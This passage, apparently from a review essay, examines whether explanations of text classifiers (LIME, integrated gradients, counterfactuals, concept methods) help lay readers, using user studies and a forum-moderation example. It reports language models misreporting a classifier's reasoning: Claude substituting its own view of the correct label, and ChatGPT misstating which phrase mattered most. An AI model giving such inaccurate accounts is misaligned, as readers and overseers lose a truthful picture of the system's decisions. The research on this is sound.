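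Individual scores varied widely around the average of 0.690. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many of the others stayed close to chance. At the two lowest levels of correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. When Baer and colleagues asked the 23 successful participants what pattern the AI used, only 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have known the rule without being able to put it into words, since shapes in a curve are hard to describe.

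Correctness therefore matters, but it isn't enough. A correct heatmap showed people where to look, but they still had to work out how the AI used what was there. Readers of text explanations have the same problem when "Karim" is highlighted. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

Better explanation methods alone may not solve the problem. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* used images to test artificial explanations designed to be simple and to point strongly to the right answer. Even these did not significantly improve how well people chose between models or predicted how an output would change.

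### Noticing when the classifier is wrong

A moderator needs to know when to overrule the classifier, but she doesn't need to predict its output because she can see it. Studies of whether explanations help with overruling usually have people make the decision themselves with varying amounts of assistance, and compare how often they are right.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used the same collection of hotel reviews as Arora and colleagues, with a classifier that was right 87% of the time. Crowdworkers, in groups of 80, each judged whether 20 reviews were genuine. Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights, without showing the classifier's label, improved their accuracy only slightly. Showing the label without highlights improved accuracy by about 21% compared with no help, and also telling them that the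 classifier was highly accurate raised the improvement to about 46%.

When the researchers showed the label with highlights but no statement, accuracy was about as high as with the statement. The statement contains no information about the specific review, so the highlights may have worked in the same way, by making the classifier look competent. Participants also responded more to the presence of a statement than to its content. They followed the classifier more often with a statement than without one, even when the number in it suggested poor performance. They still trusted the classifier's correct labels more than its incorrect ones.

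If a classifier is better than the people using it, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their accuracy. Suppose people accept 70% of a classifier's correct labels and 50% of its wrong ones, and a highlight raises both figures by 10 points. With two categories, overruling a wrong label gives the right one. If the classifier is right on 87 of 100 texts, the number of correct decisions rises from 67.4 to 74.8:

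without highlights: 0.7 × 87 + 0.5 × 13 = 67.4

with highlights: 0.8 × 87 + 0.4 × 13 = 74.8

If it is right on only 50 of 100, the number stays at 60:

without highlights: 0.7 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 60

with highlights: 0.8 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 60

The highlight affects people the same way whether the classifier is right or wrong, and it doesn't help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. A study with a very accurate classifier would still report that explanations improve decisions.

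Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, avoided this problem by choosing comments their classifier did badly on. They asked 480 crowdworkers to estimate how many people would find a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages toxic, choosing from four answers that ranged from "small minority" to "large majority". The right answers came from 54 other people's ratings of each comment. The classifier was right on 37.5% of the comments and participants without help were right on 54.4%, so copying the classifier would have made them less accurate.

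Highlights made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants who saw the classifier's estimate were right 52.5% of the time without highlights and 52.4% with them. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, so a big benefit is unlikely. Seeing the estimate raised participants' agreement with the classifier from 43.2% to 53.5%, but adding highlights did not raise it further. One part of the classifier selected the highlighted words before another part scored them, so the highlights are not post-hoc explanations. This also makes it harder to blame the result on unfaithful highlights.

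The highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. Among participants who did not see the classifier's estimate, highlights raised the share of answers that were too low from 27.6% to 35.3%, and reduced the share that were too high from 17.9% to 13.3%. The classifier usually highlighted nothing in comments it rated as harmless, so people may have taken a lack of highlights to mean that a comment was harmless. On a forum, this shift could mean that more abuse stays up and fewer harmless comments are removed. The shift was smaller, and not statistically significant, when participants also saw the estimate.

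The one clear benefit of highlights was speed. Participants who saw the estimate took 11.9 seconds per comment without highlights and 10.0 seconds with them. Saving about a sixth of the time would help a moderator with a long queue, provided that her decisions don't get worse.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. They noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone beat both the person and the team, which is what one would expect if explanations mainly persuade. In their experiments on three datasets, the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its recommendations improved joint accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether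 or not it was correct.

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on the model, but Carton and colleagues found no such effect. The two studies used different tasks and displays, and Carton's participants saw a classifier that was often wrong, which may have made them wary. Explanations did not make people better at separating right outputs from wrong ones in either study.

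Explanations written as sentences have done better in at least one study of moderation. *BiasX* (2023) reports that, in an experiment with over 450 participants, short explanations of the social bias implied by a post helped people recognise subtly toxic posts. These explanations give a moderator information she might have missed, whereas a highlight only marks words she can already read and leaves her to work out why they might matter.

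### The feeling of understanding

Users' ratings of an explanation may not show whether it helps them predict the classifier. A company may still be tempted to rely on ratings, since users cannot check an explanation against the model. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On film reviews, LIME received the highest average rating, 4.78, although it had improved predictions by only one percentage point. The ratings also didn't predict who would answer correctly. When a participant rated an explanation of a review 5 instead of 4, the chance of a correct prediction changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, a range that includes zero.

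Baer and colleagues found the same gap with their curves. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% correctness, where predictions were barely better than chance, 40% and 37% still agreed. Participants' ratings were weakly to moderately related to their accuracy when the explanations were fully correct, and mostly unrelated when they were not. Self-reports are therefore least informative when the explanations are poor, which is when a company would most need to know that users don't understand the AI.

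Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared user reactions to four types of explanation of a film-review classifier. Two were LIME and Anchor, and the others were a decision tree and a logistic regression that imitated the classifier to describe its general behaviour. Forty-two people labelled reviews with and without the explanations, rated their satisfaction with the explanations from 1 to 5, and chose the one they trusted most.

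Satisfaction was highest for the regression (3.04), followed by the tree (2.96), Anchor (2.62) and LIME (2.55). Of 39 valid answers about trust, 27 favoured the regression, 9 the tree, 2 LIME and 1 Anchor. Yet Anchor seemed to speed up people's answers the most. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that the general explanations contained words that fit common sense, while the local ones included rarer words that felt unnatural.

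Although people gave LIME low ratings, its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the effect of removing the words in a separate test. People trusted the regression, and it did reproduce 99% of the classifier's labels. But they had no way to check how accurately either one described the classifier, and seem to have judged by whether the words looked relevant to a film review. The study did not test whether any of the explanations helped people predict the classifier or catch its errors.

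People can make better decisions with explanations they find harder to understand. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on loan applications with help from an AI. Explanations that scored the features of an application did not improve their decisions compared with the other kinds of help. Explanations that described what would have changed the AI's recommendation improved accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand. A company that chose the explanations its customers found clearest might therefore reject the more useful kind.

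### Do crowdworkers tell us anything about real users?

Most participants in these studies were crowdworkers who spent between a few minutes and an hour and a half on a task that had no consequences for them. They may not have tried as hard as a moderator who has to answer for her decisions, or an applicant whose job is at stake. Some clearly had difficulty. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 165 people who failed a simple check of whether they understood the display, and 14% of the 335 who passed gave answers that looked random. In Baer's experiment, 23 of the 200 participants described only the coloured areas when asked what pattern the AI used.

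Lack of effort was probably not the main problem, however, because some explanations did help. Arora's participants all came from the same marketplace and worked under the same conditions, with a bonus for each correct guess and each changed label. Those who saw lists of typical words changed two and a half times as many labels as those who saw no explanation. Participants were evidently able and willing to use helpful information, which LIME's highlights didn't provide. Hase and Bansal's students had relevant training and took the tests in person, and LIME helped them with income data but hardly at all with reviews.

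The objection is stronger for moderators. They know the forum's rules and its regular users, they see thousands of comments, and they sometimes learn that a decision was wrong. Over months they might learn that a highlighted name is a sign of a wrong decision, which nobody could learn in an hour. They might also stop looking at the highlights, or get used to accepting whatever is highlighted. None of the experiments on highlights in this section followed working moderators long enough to find out.

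The text studies are also old enough that their results may not carry over to large language models. Lai and Tan, Carton, Arora, and Hase and Bansal published between 2018 and 2021 and used linear models, BERT or older networks. Their results remain relevant because companies still fine-tune models like BERT. The newer experiments by Baer, Bin Rawshan, and Cau and Spano used curves, tables and loan applications. They help explain the earlier failures and suggest that correct explanations and visible directions can help some people, but they don't show that highlights on text now work better.

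The studies are more likely to overestimate than underestimate how much explanations help the person whose comment was removed. He cares more about the outcome than any crowdworker, and he knows what he meant. But he gets a highlight for only one comment and can't see how the classifier treats another, while Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 explained examples, and Arora's worked through 20 and saw how the classifier responded to every edit.

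## What would an explanation need in order to give a lay reader the model's reasons?

To give a lay reader the model's reasons, an explanation must describe them accurately, and the reader must understand them as intended. Researchers disagree about how accurate the explanation must be, partly because "reason" has several senses and a classifier may not have reasons in all of them.

### What could a classifier's reason be?

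The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, a motivating reason is a consideration on which someone acts, and an explanatory reason explains why they acted. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills his wife because Iago has tricked him into believing that she is unfaithful. He has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is that he believes she is unfaithful.

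The normative reason for removing the town forum comment about Karim is that it is a threat, but the explanatory reason for its high score is that it contains the name "Karim". *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) uses "reason-giving" in law to cover both explanations and justifications. That suits a judge, whose stated grounds are supposed to be the ones that decided the case, but the name caused the classifier's score without justifying it.

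It is harder to say what a classifier's motivating reason would be. On most accounts, people can act on a consideration only if they at least believe it, and a program that turns numbers into a score doesn't obviously believe anything. The nearest equivalent is what the classifier represents, for example whether it represents "Karim" as the name of one particular man or as a name typical of some ethnic group.

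Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, a philosophical book about what the outputs of AI systems mean, imagine a bank customer, Lucie, who gets a poor credit score from a neural network. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections and lets her watch the calculation, but this doesn't help her find out whether the cause was her income, her late card payments or the French film fans she follows on Twitter. Cappelen and Dever argue that a reason has to be about something, and that what a network's states are about depends on external factors such as its history, not on its internal structure. They also point out that people have always explained their decisions without knowing how their brains are wired. They leave open which of the three kinds of reason an AI system's explanation should give.

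They are right that Lucie doesn't need the weights, but a sensible story isn't enough. People can lie or be mistaken about why they decided something, and so can a bank explaining its network's decision. The bank could answer Lucie's question by changing her income or payment record and running the network again, without looking at its connections. The comment's author also needs explanatory reasons first, so that he can compare them with the forum's rules and see whether they are also good reasons.

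### What readers add for themselves

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) draws on psychological research into how people explain what others do. People ask how the actor saw the situation, what in the world made the actor see it that way, and what else contributed to the outcome. They understand each of these by contrast with a case in which things went differently. The paper's example is a self-driving car that hits a wall after its software misreads a speed sign. The table applies this scheme to the forum comment.

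| Part of the account | Car accident | Removed comment |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the representation | A 20 km/h sign and debris on the camera | "Karim" in the comment, and the older abusive comments |
| What the system represented | A limit of 50 km/h | Unknown |
| External causes | A bump in the road that the car could not detect | The forum's rule that anything above 0.8 comes down until a moderator reviews it |
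| Contrast | Last week, with a clean camera, the car drove at 20 km/h and had no accident | The same comment about Peter scores 0.6 and stays up |

A highlight shows the reader which word affected the score, but that is only part of the model's reasons. Suppose a classifier labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as a positive restaurant review and the explanation marks "Mexican". Jacovi and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell whether the classifier represents the word as a nationality or as a type of food. The reader therefore doesn't know whether to compare the review with "Best Indian I've ever had!" or "Best fish I've ever had!"

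Readers fill such gaps themselves, often by imagining what they would have been thinking if they had made the decision. If the commenter sees "Karim" coloured, he may conclude that Karim is a councillor whom the forum protects from criticism. That would be a reasonable guess about a human moderator, but it is wrong about the classifier. Jacovi and colleagues add that readers draw general conclusions even from an explanation of a single output, so the commenter may also expect the forum to remove his polite criticism of other councillors.

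Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation succeeds if it leaves the reader with a coherent mental model, meaning one that later observations of the system do not contradict. A contradiction is not a failure as long as the reader can revise the mental model, so they recommend letting people test their guesses on the system. They consider faithfulness useful but not strictly necessary. People accept explanations from one another without proof that they are correct, and nobody can fully verify an explanation of a neural network. People can still search for contradictions, and Jacovi and colleagues leave it to society or regulators to decide how long a search is enough.

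This standard suits a moderator better than the comment's author. A moderator who thinks that the classifier reacts to threats will eventually see it flag the comment about Karim's bakery and have to revise that theory. The author sees only one decision, so nothing contradicts his theory about protected councillors. Even a long series of observations can fit a false theory. If everyone who mentioned the council meeting also mentioned Karim, a reader who thought that the classifier reacted to the words "council meeting" might predict its scores well and still be wrong about the cause.

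### How far may an explanation depart from the model?

Other researchers hold that an explanation that differs from the model cannot give the model's reasons. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, quotes critics who say that post-hoc methods produce rationales that are "not necessarily the actual reasons" for a prediction. He calls this the rationalization objection. LIME's formula doesn't calculate what the classifier calculates, and it sometimes gives a different result, so the critics conclude that it provides only an illusion of understanding. *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* argues that explainability should not be a moral or legal requirement unless it meets certain standards, one of which is making the actual reasons for a decision transparent. The paper says the prevailing methods cannot do this.

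Fleisher replies that scientific models also misrepresent what they describe. Newtonian mechanics is strictly speaking false, but students who learn it come to understand why objects fall. He thinks LIME's formula can help people understand a classifier in the same way. He is right that simplification alone is not a reason to reject an explanation.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to tell acceptable simplifications from deceptive ones. She adopts the view that a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. The ideal gas law passes this test. It falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the result. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed the test because it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption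 put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan finds that the leading feature-importance methods are also prone to failing the test.

Word scores for "not bad" don't give a lay reader the model's reasons, because they don't show that "not" reverses "bad" and makes the review positive. Leaving forty words uncoloured because they barely affect the score, however, would be harmless.

A simplified explanation can be useful without giving the actual reasons. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) concedes that such explanations are no "silver bullet" but concludes that they remain a useful strategy for dealing with opaque medical systems. Fleisher defends LIME, but he holds that when an organisation owes someone reasons, the explanation must be true about what made the difference, and the person must be able to understand it. If a bank tells an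 applicant that it refused her loan because her income was too low, her income must really have driven the decision.

### Faithful and still misleading

Highlighting the words a classifier used doesn't guarantee that readers will understand its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg examined classifiers in which one component selects some of the words and a second chooses a label from those words alone. Researchers usually call highlights of the selected words faithful because the second component received no others.

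Jacovi and Goldberg imagine such a system labelling the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" as negative. The selecting component may have learned that "Iran" is a strong sign of a negative review, while the people who marked words for its training never marked a country. It could then pass on "disappointed" only when "Iran" has already led it towards a negative label. The second component outputs "negative", and the reader sees "disappointed" highlighted, which looks sensible but hides the influence of "Iran".

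The positions of the highlighted words can help predict the label, even without the words themselves. A separate classifier that received only the positions scored up to 69% on film reviews, where guessing would score 50%, and up to 42% on news topics, where guessing would score 25%. Nothing in the design of the original systems prevents them from using the positions as a code, but these results don't prove that they did.

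Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations to be faithful and aligned, meaning that they convey information in the way readers expect. They propose that the classifier first label the whole text. Another step then selects some of the words, and the classifier must give those words alone the same label. A reader can rely on the modest claim that the marked words support the label. But a long, mixed review might pass this check with only "nice" marked, which would tell the reader almost nothing.

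Adding a contrast can make highlights more informative. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank water instead of nothing, but not why he chose water over tea. In one example, a classifier put a news story about a fault in Siemens phones under science and technology when it belonged under business. It labelled the story correctly without the headline, and adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to change the label. This shows a reader which words led the classifier to choose science and technology over business.

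Training the system to produce convincing highlights, in order to avoid strange ones, would be pursuing plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg call an ethical issue because readers want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. If the classifier is wrong, a convincing explanation turns an innocent mistake into something closer to a lie. Jacovi and Goldberg also co-wrote the paper on folk concepts, which relaxes the demand for faithfulness. But that paper is also about explaining what a system did, not justifying it, and a belief that survives repeated tests is better than one that only sounds right.

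### Why "fit" counts against a car part

Even a faithful highlight can puzzle readers if they don't know why the word matters. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied this with Amazon reviews in five product categories. They trained a classifier for each category on 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five. The classifiers were logistic regressions, so each word had a fixed weight.

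In reviews of car products, "fit" counted towards a negative label. Buyers expect a part to fit, so they mostly mention it when the part didn't. "Problems" was a positive sign, and the positive reviews contained phrases like "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Minutes" was positive for car products, which people can install in minutes, but negative for pet products, which can break within minutes. These regularities hold in new reviews, unlike the forum classifier's reaction to "Karim".

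In a preliminary task, the study's 300 participants judged whether words sounded positive or negative. Their judgments correlated closely with ratings from BART, a language model (0.91 over 600 words), so a program could flag in advance the highlights likely to puzzle people. For the main task, the researchers used BART to pick words that would seem to have the wrong sentiment or none.

Each participant then saw four such words in one of six interfaces, with 50 people per interface. One interface offered no help. Three each offered one kind of help, either a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word, 25 reviews of each kind, or common phrases containing the word. The other two combined the chart with either the reviews or the phrases. Participants said which sentiment the word predicted, listed situations in which a reviewer would use it that way, and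 said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The table shows which interfaces did significantly better than no help.

| Help shown | Correct sentiment | Correct sentiment, and accepted the word as strong evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chart and reviews | Yes | Yes | No |
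| Chart and phrases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without help, participants got the sentiment right half the time, no better than guessing. Those who saw only the chart did better than those without help, but did not rate the system as significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Both combinations improved all three ratings. None of the interfaces made participants more confident in their answers.

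The chart's success is unsurprising because it nearly shows the answer. Participants could see which sentiment was more common without knowing why. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept that a model is doing the right thing without understanding the reason. The phrases supply a reason, but they can support either sentiment, since "minutes" appears in sensible phrases in both positive and negative reviews. Readers need the chart to know which use is more common, which may be why the combinations worked better.

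The study supports explaining why a word predicts a label, but it provides limited evidence about a neural network's reasons. With logistic regression, a word's weight is known exactly, and the only open question is how the training data led to it. A neural network might use the same word differently in each sentence, so a phrase that is common in the training data may not be what affected a particular output.

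The researchers' program also kept only phrases that BART confidently judged to express the sentiment in question, so it would have left out a strange pattern in the data. These classifiers scored single words, so they never treated "without any problems" as a unit. The phrase helps to explain why training gave "problems" a positive value, but a reader could easily think that the classifier had recognised the whole phrase.

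Finally, every word in the main task was useful evidence, and the correct answer to whether an AI system should rely on it was always yes. The study therefore can't show whether people would reject a bad association. A chart for "Karim" would show that moderators had removed most comments containing the name, and the examples would be full of abuse. Some readers might conclude that the name is a fair reason to remove a comment.

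### Five conditions

Taken together, these arguments and results suggest that an explanation gives a lay reader a classifier's reasons if it meets five conditions:

1. It is faithful. The features it names made the difference to the output, and its simplifications leave out only what made no difference.
2. It uses units that the reader understands, both for the features and for the size of their effect.
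3. It is contrastive. It says what the output is being compared with, and the comparison is one that the reader cares about.
4. It says why the feature predicts the label, so that the reader doesn't have to guess.
5. Someone has checked what readers conclude from it.

An explanation that meets the first four requirements could be quite short. The forum could tell the comment's author that his comment scored 0.91 and that the same comment about Peter scores 0.6, below the 0.8 at which comments are removed. It could add that most of the older comments naming a Karim were abusive, and that the program probably learned to associate the name with abuse. The scores come from running the classifier twice, but the explanation for the difference is less certain. The engineer could test it by retraining the classifier without those older comments and checking whether the difference disappears. The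 forum would still have to justify the removal separately.

Not every reader needs an explanation that meets all five conditions. The author does, but the engineer can do without familiar units, and a moderator may need only the comparison with Peter to see that she should ignore the score.

### How LIME and integrated gradients measure up

Neither method is reliably faithful. Each missed many planted tokens in some of the earlier tests, and both misrepresent words that matter only together.

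LIME uses better units, because anyone can understand the presence or absence of a word. The sizes of the scores are hard to interpret in both cases. If "Karim" had a LIME score of 0.3, the comment's author might reasonably but wrongly expect that removing the name would lower the comment's score by 0.3.

LIME and integrated gradients both compare the text with something else, but seldom with something a reader would choose. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that LIME compares the text with all its altered copies together, many of which are not natural language. Integrated gradients compares it with a single baseline, usually all zeros, which does not correspond to any text.

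A user could choose a more meaningful baseline, such as the same comment with "Peter" in place of "Karim". Integrated gradients multiplies each score by the difference between the input and the baseline. That difference is zero for every word except the name, so all the other words get a score of zero. Since the scores have to add up to the difference between the two outputs, "Karim" gets 0.91 − 0.6 = 0.31, if each name is a single token. This is a faithful answer to why this comment came down and the one about Peter didn't. But running the classifier on both comments and subtracting the outputs gives the same number, without calculating any gradients.

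Neither method shows why a word predicts a label. Qu and colleagues note that explanations of this type, including those from LIME and integrated gradients, take the form "feature x matters for label y" and rely on readers being able to make sense of it. Readers usually can for "superb" in a film review, but they have to invent a reason why "fit" or "Karim" would matter.

Whether anyone checks what readers conclude depends on the people who use the method. In the checks on text so far, neither method significantly improved people's predictions for new reviews. A forum could run its own check before sending out highlights by showing the author's highlighted comment to a few dozen lay people and asking whether the same comment about Peter would have been removed, and whether one about Karim's bakery would stay up.

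However, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that prediction tests can miss a hidden cause like "Iran", because a reader who believes that "disappointed" caused the score will also predict "negative". The forum would therefore also have to ask people what they think caused the score, and compare their answers with what happens to the score when the forum changes the text.

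## Do other kinds of explanation come closer?

Several alternatives meet some of the five conditions better than LIME and integrated gradients do, but none meets all of them. The smallest change is to score phrases instead of single words.

### Scoring phrases that the user chooses

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users decide which words belong together. The tool removes these groups in many combinations, runs the language model on each version, and calculates a Shapley value for each group. In the paper's example, the prompt asks GPT-4o-mini whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat. It correctly answers no. Scores for whole sentences identified the right sentences, but the user couldn't tell whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. After the user split off "specialize in steak tartare"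 and "signature and only dish", both got high scores. A measure of how well the scores predict the effect of removing or restoring text rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

Ten people built explanations with the tool. Four experts compared these with explanations from two automatic methods and preferred the human-made ones 64% of the time, against 28% and 8% for the automatic methods. The four users without machine learning experience rated the tool's ease of use 3.0 out of 7, while the six with experience rated it 5.0.

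Phrases are better units for a lay reader, but grouping words by meaning can also hide the cause. On the town forum, most people would treat "Karim should watch his back" as one group. The phrase would get a high score and pass the removal test, and the reader would conclude that the classifier had reacted to the threat.

### Showing an edit that changes the label

A counterfactual text is an edited copy of the input that gets a different label. *iFlip* (2026) gives the example of "The movie was boring", which a model labels negative, and "The movie was great", which it labels positive. Only the model's label has to change, whether or not the new label is correct. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write the search for the best edit as

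x′ = argmin d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where *f* is the classifier, *x* the original text and *d* a measure of distance between texts. Nobody can search all possible texts, so recent methods ask a large language model for a small edit. The prompts in *FitCF* (2025) include words that "might be important" for the current label, so attribution scores can suggest where to edit.

The main advantage of a counterfactual is that one run of the classifier shows whether the edit changes the label. It also uses ordinary words and compares the text with another that the reader can understand. But it doesn't show why the edited word matters. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Counterfactuals improved loan decisions in Cau and Spano's experiment, but in Hase and Bansal's, a series of edits ending in a different label did not help people predict a film-review classifier's output.

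The difficulty is that many edits can change the same label. Kalyvas and colleagues measure closeness as 1 minus the ratio of the number of edits to the length of the longer text. Counted in words, replacing "boring" with "great" in a four-word sentence scores 0.75, while inserting "never" before "boring" scores 0.8 because the longer text now has five words. If both edits change the label, the second counts as closer, although a reader may learn more from the first about the words the classifier relies on.

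The closest edit may not identify a recognisable cause. Suppose that adding "thanks" to the comment about Karim lowered its score from 0.91 to 0.79, just under the forum's limit. The comment would have stayed up with that word, but a missing "thanks" is hardly the reason it came down. An explanation would be much more informative if it also reported that the comment scores 0.6 with "Peter" in place of "Karim".

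*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) makes a different criticism of closeness measures, that users and designers may disagree about how much effort a change takes. It reports studies with 20 crowdworkers and then with 41 people in credit application scenarios, and recommends measures adapted to the user. Such measures suit an applicant who wants to know what to do next, but someone who wants the classifier's reasons may need to hear about a feature she can't change, such as her name.

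As with highlights, people can rate plausible counterfactuals higher than faithful ones. Participants in the *iFlip* study rated, among other things, whether the edited text fully justified its new label. Replacing "Karim" with "Peter" would fail by that standard, because a threat against Peter is not harmless.

### Concepts inside the classifier

Concept-level explanation methods search for patterns inside the model that correspond to ideas. They could help to show what kind of name the classifier reacts to, which a word score for "Karim" does not show. TCAV requires the user to define the concepts first, but newer methods can find candidate concepts without such definitions.

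Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. At a chosen layer, the classifier represents each token as 768 numbers. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct those numbers using 6,144 internal units, of which only 8 can be active for any token. This limit encourages each unit to specialise. A person interprets a unit by reading the passages that activate it. One unit responded to sports statistics. When articles activated this unit, the classifier labelled them as sports and was mostly right.

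The researchers' tool ranks units by how often they occur with a given label or error. This is a good way to find candidates, but it doesn't prove that the classifier used them. An article full of match statistics, for example, contains many other signs of sport that the classifier could have used instead. To establish the cause, someone would have to switch the unit off and see whether the label changes. Eshuijs and colleagues did something similar when they copied internal values between runs.

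Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders tried the tool. They generally liked it, but some units had no clear meaning, and the short passages it showed often left out context that had affected the unit. A passage copied into the tool's test box could activate the unit differently from the original. If specialists have this trouble, a lay reader would need someone else to name the concept and check the name against new texts.

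Researchers sometimes replace human readers with a language model that tries to predict the classifier's labels from concept explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a model, like the people in forward simulation tests, can bypass the explanations and give its own answer. One of the paper's prompts therefore instructs the model to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree".

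### Should one use a transparent classifier instead?

A classifier can also be built so that it has to decide through its concepts. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, trained one with 20 concepts, which it learned without labelled examples of them. A language model first encodes the text, and a further component assigns each token mainly to a few concepts. The classifier adds up each concept's activation over the whole text and calculates its scores as

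ŷ = Wt

where *t* is the list of 20 totals and *W* contains a weight for each combination of concept and label. If a concept has a total of 1.5 and a weight of 2 for a label, it contributes exactly 3 to that label's score. Nobody has to estimate this contribution afterwards.

To make the concepts understandable, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each one from its ten strongest examples. A smaller model then marked where the described concept occurred in other texts. Further training reduced the differences between these marks and the concept's activations. This training changes what the classifier computes, so it does more than make the explanations sound better.

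Sun and colleagues report accuracy comparable to or better than that of opaque classifiers based on BERT and the similar model RoBERTa across seven datasets. Their concepts also did better in human studies than those of existing methods, they report. Transparency therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, but only the last step of their classifier is transparent. The encoder has already mixed information from the whole text into each token, so a concept called "threat" could still respond more strongly when a certain name is nearby. Classifiers that must decide from a selected extract have a similar weakness. In the review discussed earlier, "Iran" could determine whether "disappointed" was selected.

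Some researchers, the best known being the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argue that high-stakes decisions should use transparent models instead of explanations of opaque ones. Such explanations may be false, and Madsen and colleagues also report doubt about whether it is reasonable to expect an explanation of a model that nobody designed to be explained. A person refused a job needs the actual reason, and a transparent model can provide it without a second procedure that might get it wrong.

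In their survey, Madsen and colleagues reply that transparent methods often have to be designed for a particular task, which is difficult and rarely happens in industry. Post-hoc methods work with models already in use, so they could do more good if their explanations were accurate. The researchers also point out that "transparent" models are often only partly transparent. For example, a system may answer questions by writing out a plan such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest", but how it arrives at the plan remains opaque.

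The reply is strongest for models that are already deployed and for tasks where no transparent model performs well. It is weaker for a new CV classifier, because the employer can test a transparent model before choosing. If the transparent model is about as accurate as the opaque one, the difficulty of building it is a poor reason to give applicants explanations that may be false. But a transparent classifier still needs explaining. Qu and colleagues' classifiers gave every word a known weight, and people were still puzzled that "fit" counted against a car part.

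### Turning the scores into sentences

Many people find sentences easier to read than coloured text, so developers now have language models describe attribution scores in prose. *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models* (Lungu and Trăușan-Matu, 2025) does this with ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. It calculates LIME and SHAP scores for film reviews that a small sentiment classifier had labelled, some correctly and some incorrectly, and gives the results to each model with five different prompts.

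The models mostly wrote good prose when the classifier was right, but often added comments of their own when it was wrong. Claude sometimes recognised that the label was wrong and wrote about the words that supported the correct label instead. When told which label the classifier had given, it changed the label in its text but kept the rest of the explanation much the same. The researchers did not see this problem with ChatGPT or Llama, but ChatGPT described a phrase with a score of −0.174 as the most influential for a negative label, and then mentioned another with about twice that score.

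Telling the models to stick to the scores and leave out their opinions helped only partly. Leaving out the numbers made the text easier to read but also removed the evidence readers could have used to notice the contradiction. The researchers based these findings on their own reading of older models' outputs, so the findings show what can go wrong but not how often it happens now.

The added comments were sometimes useful. One test review read, "Would never watch again. Absolutely terrible overall. The ending was decent." The classifier gave "decent" more weight than all the negative phrases together, and the language models' comments flagged this as abnormal. An engineer would welcome that information, but an end-user who receives the classifier's scores mixed with a second model's comments can't tell which is which.

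Dhaini and colleagues tried to prevent such additions in EvalxNLP by using a language model only to put the scores into words, but they had not yet tested this part of the tool with people. A safer option is a fixed sentence with blanks for the highest-scoring parts of the text. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two options on question answering. GPT-5-mini acted as the reader and predicted how another model would answer a second question about the same passage, first without and then with an explanation of that model's first answer. The table shows the change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

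| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording, top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Fixed wording, top sentence and token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fixed wording, top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top-scoring evidence reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The model's own reason, given after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
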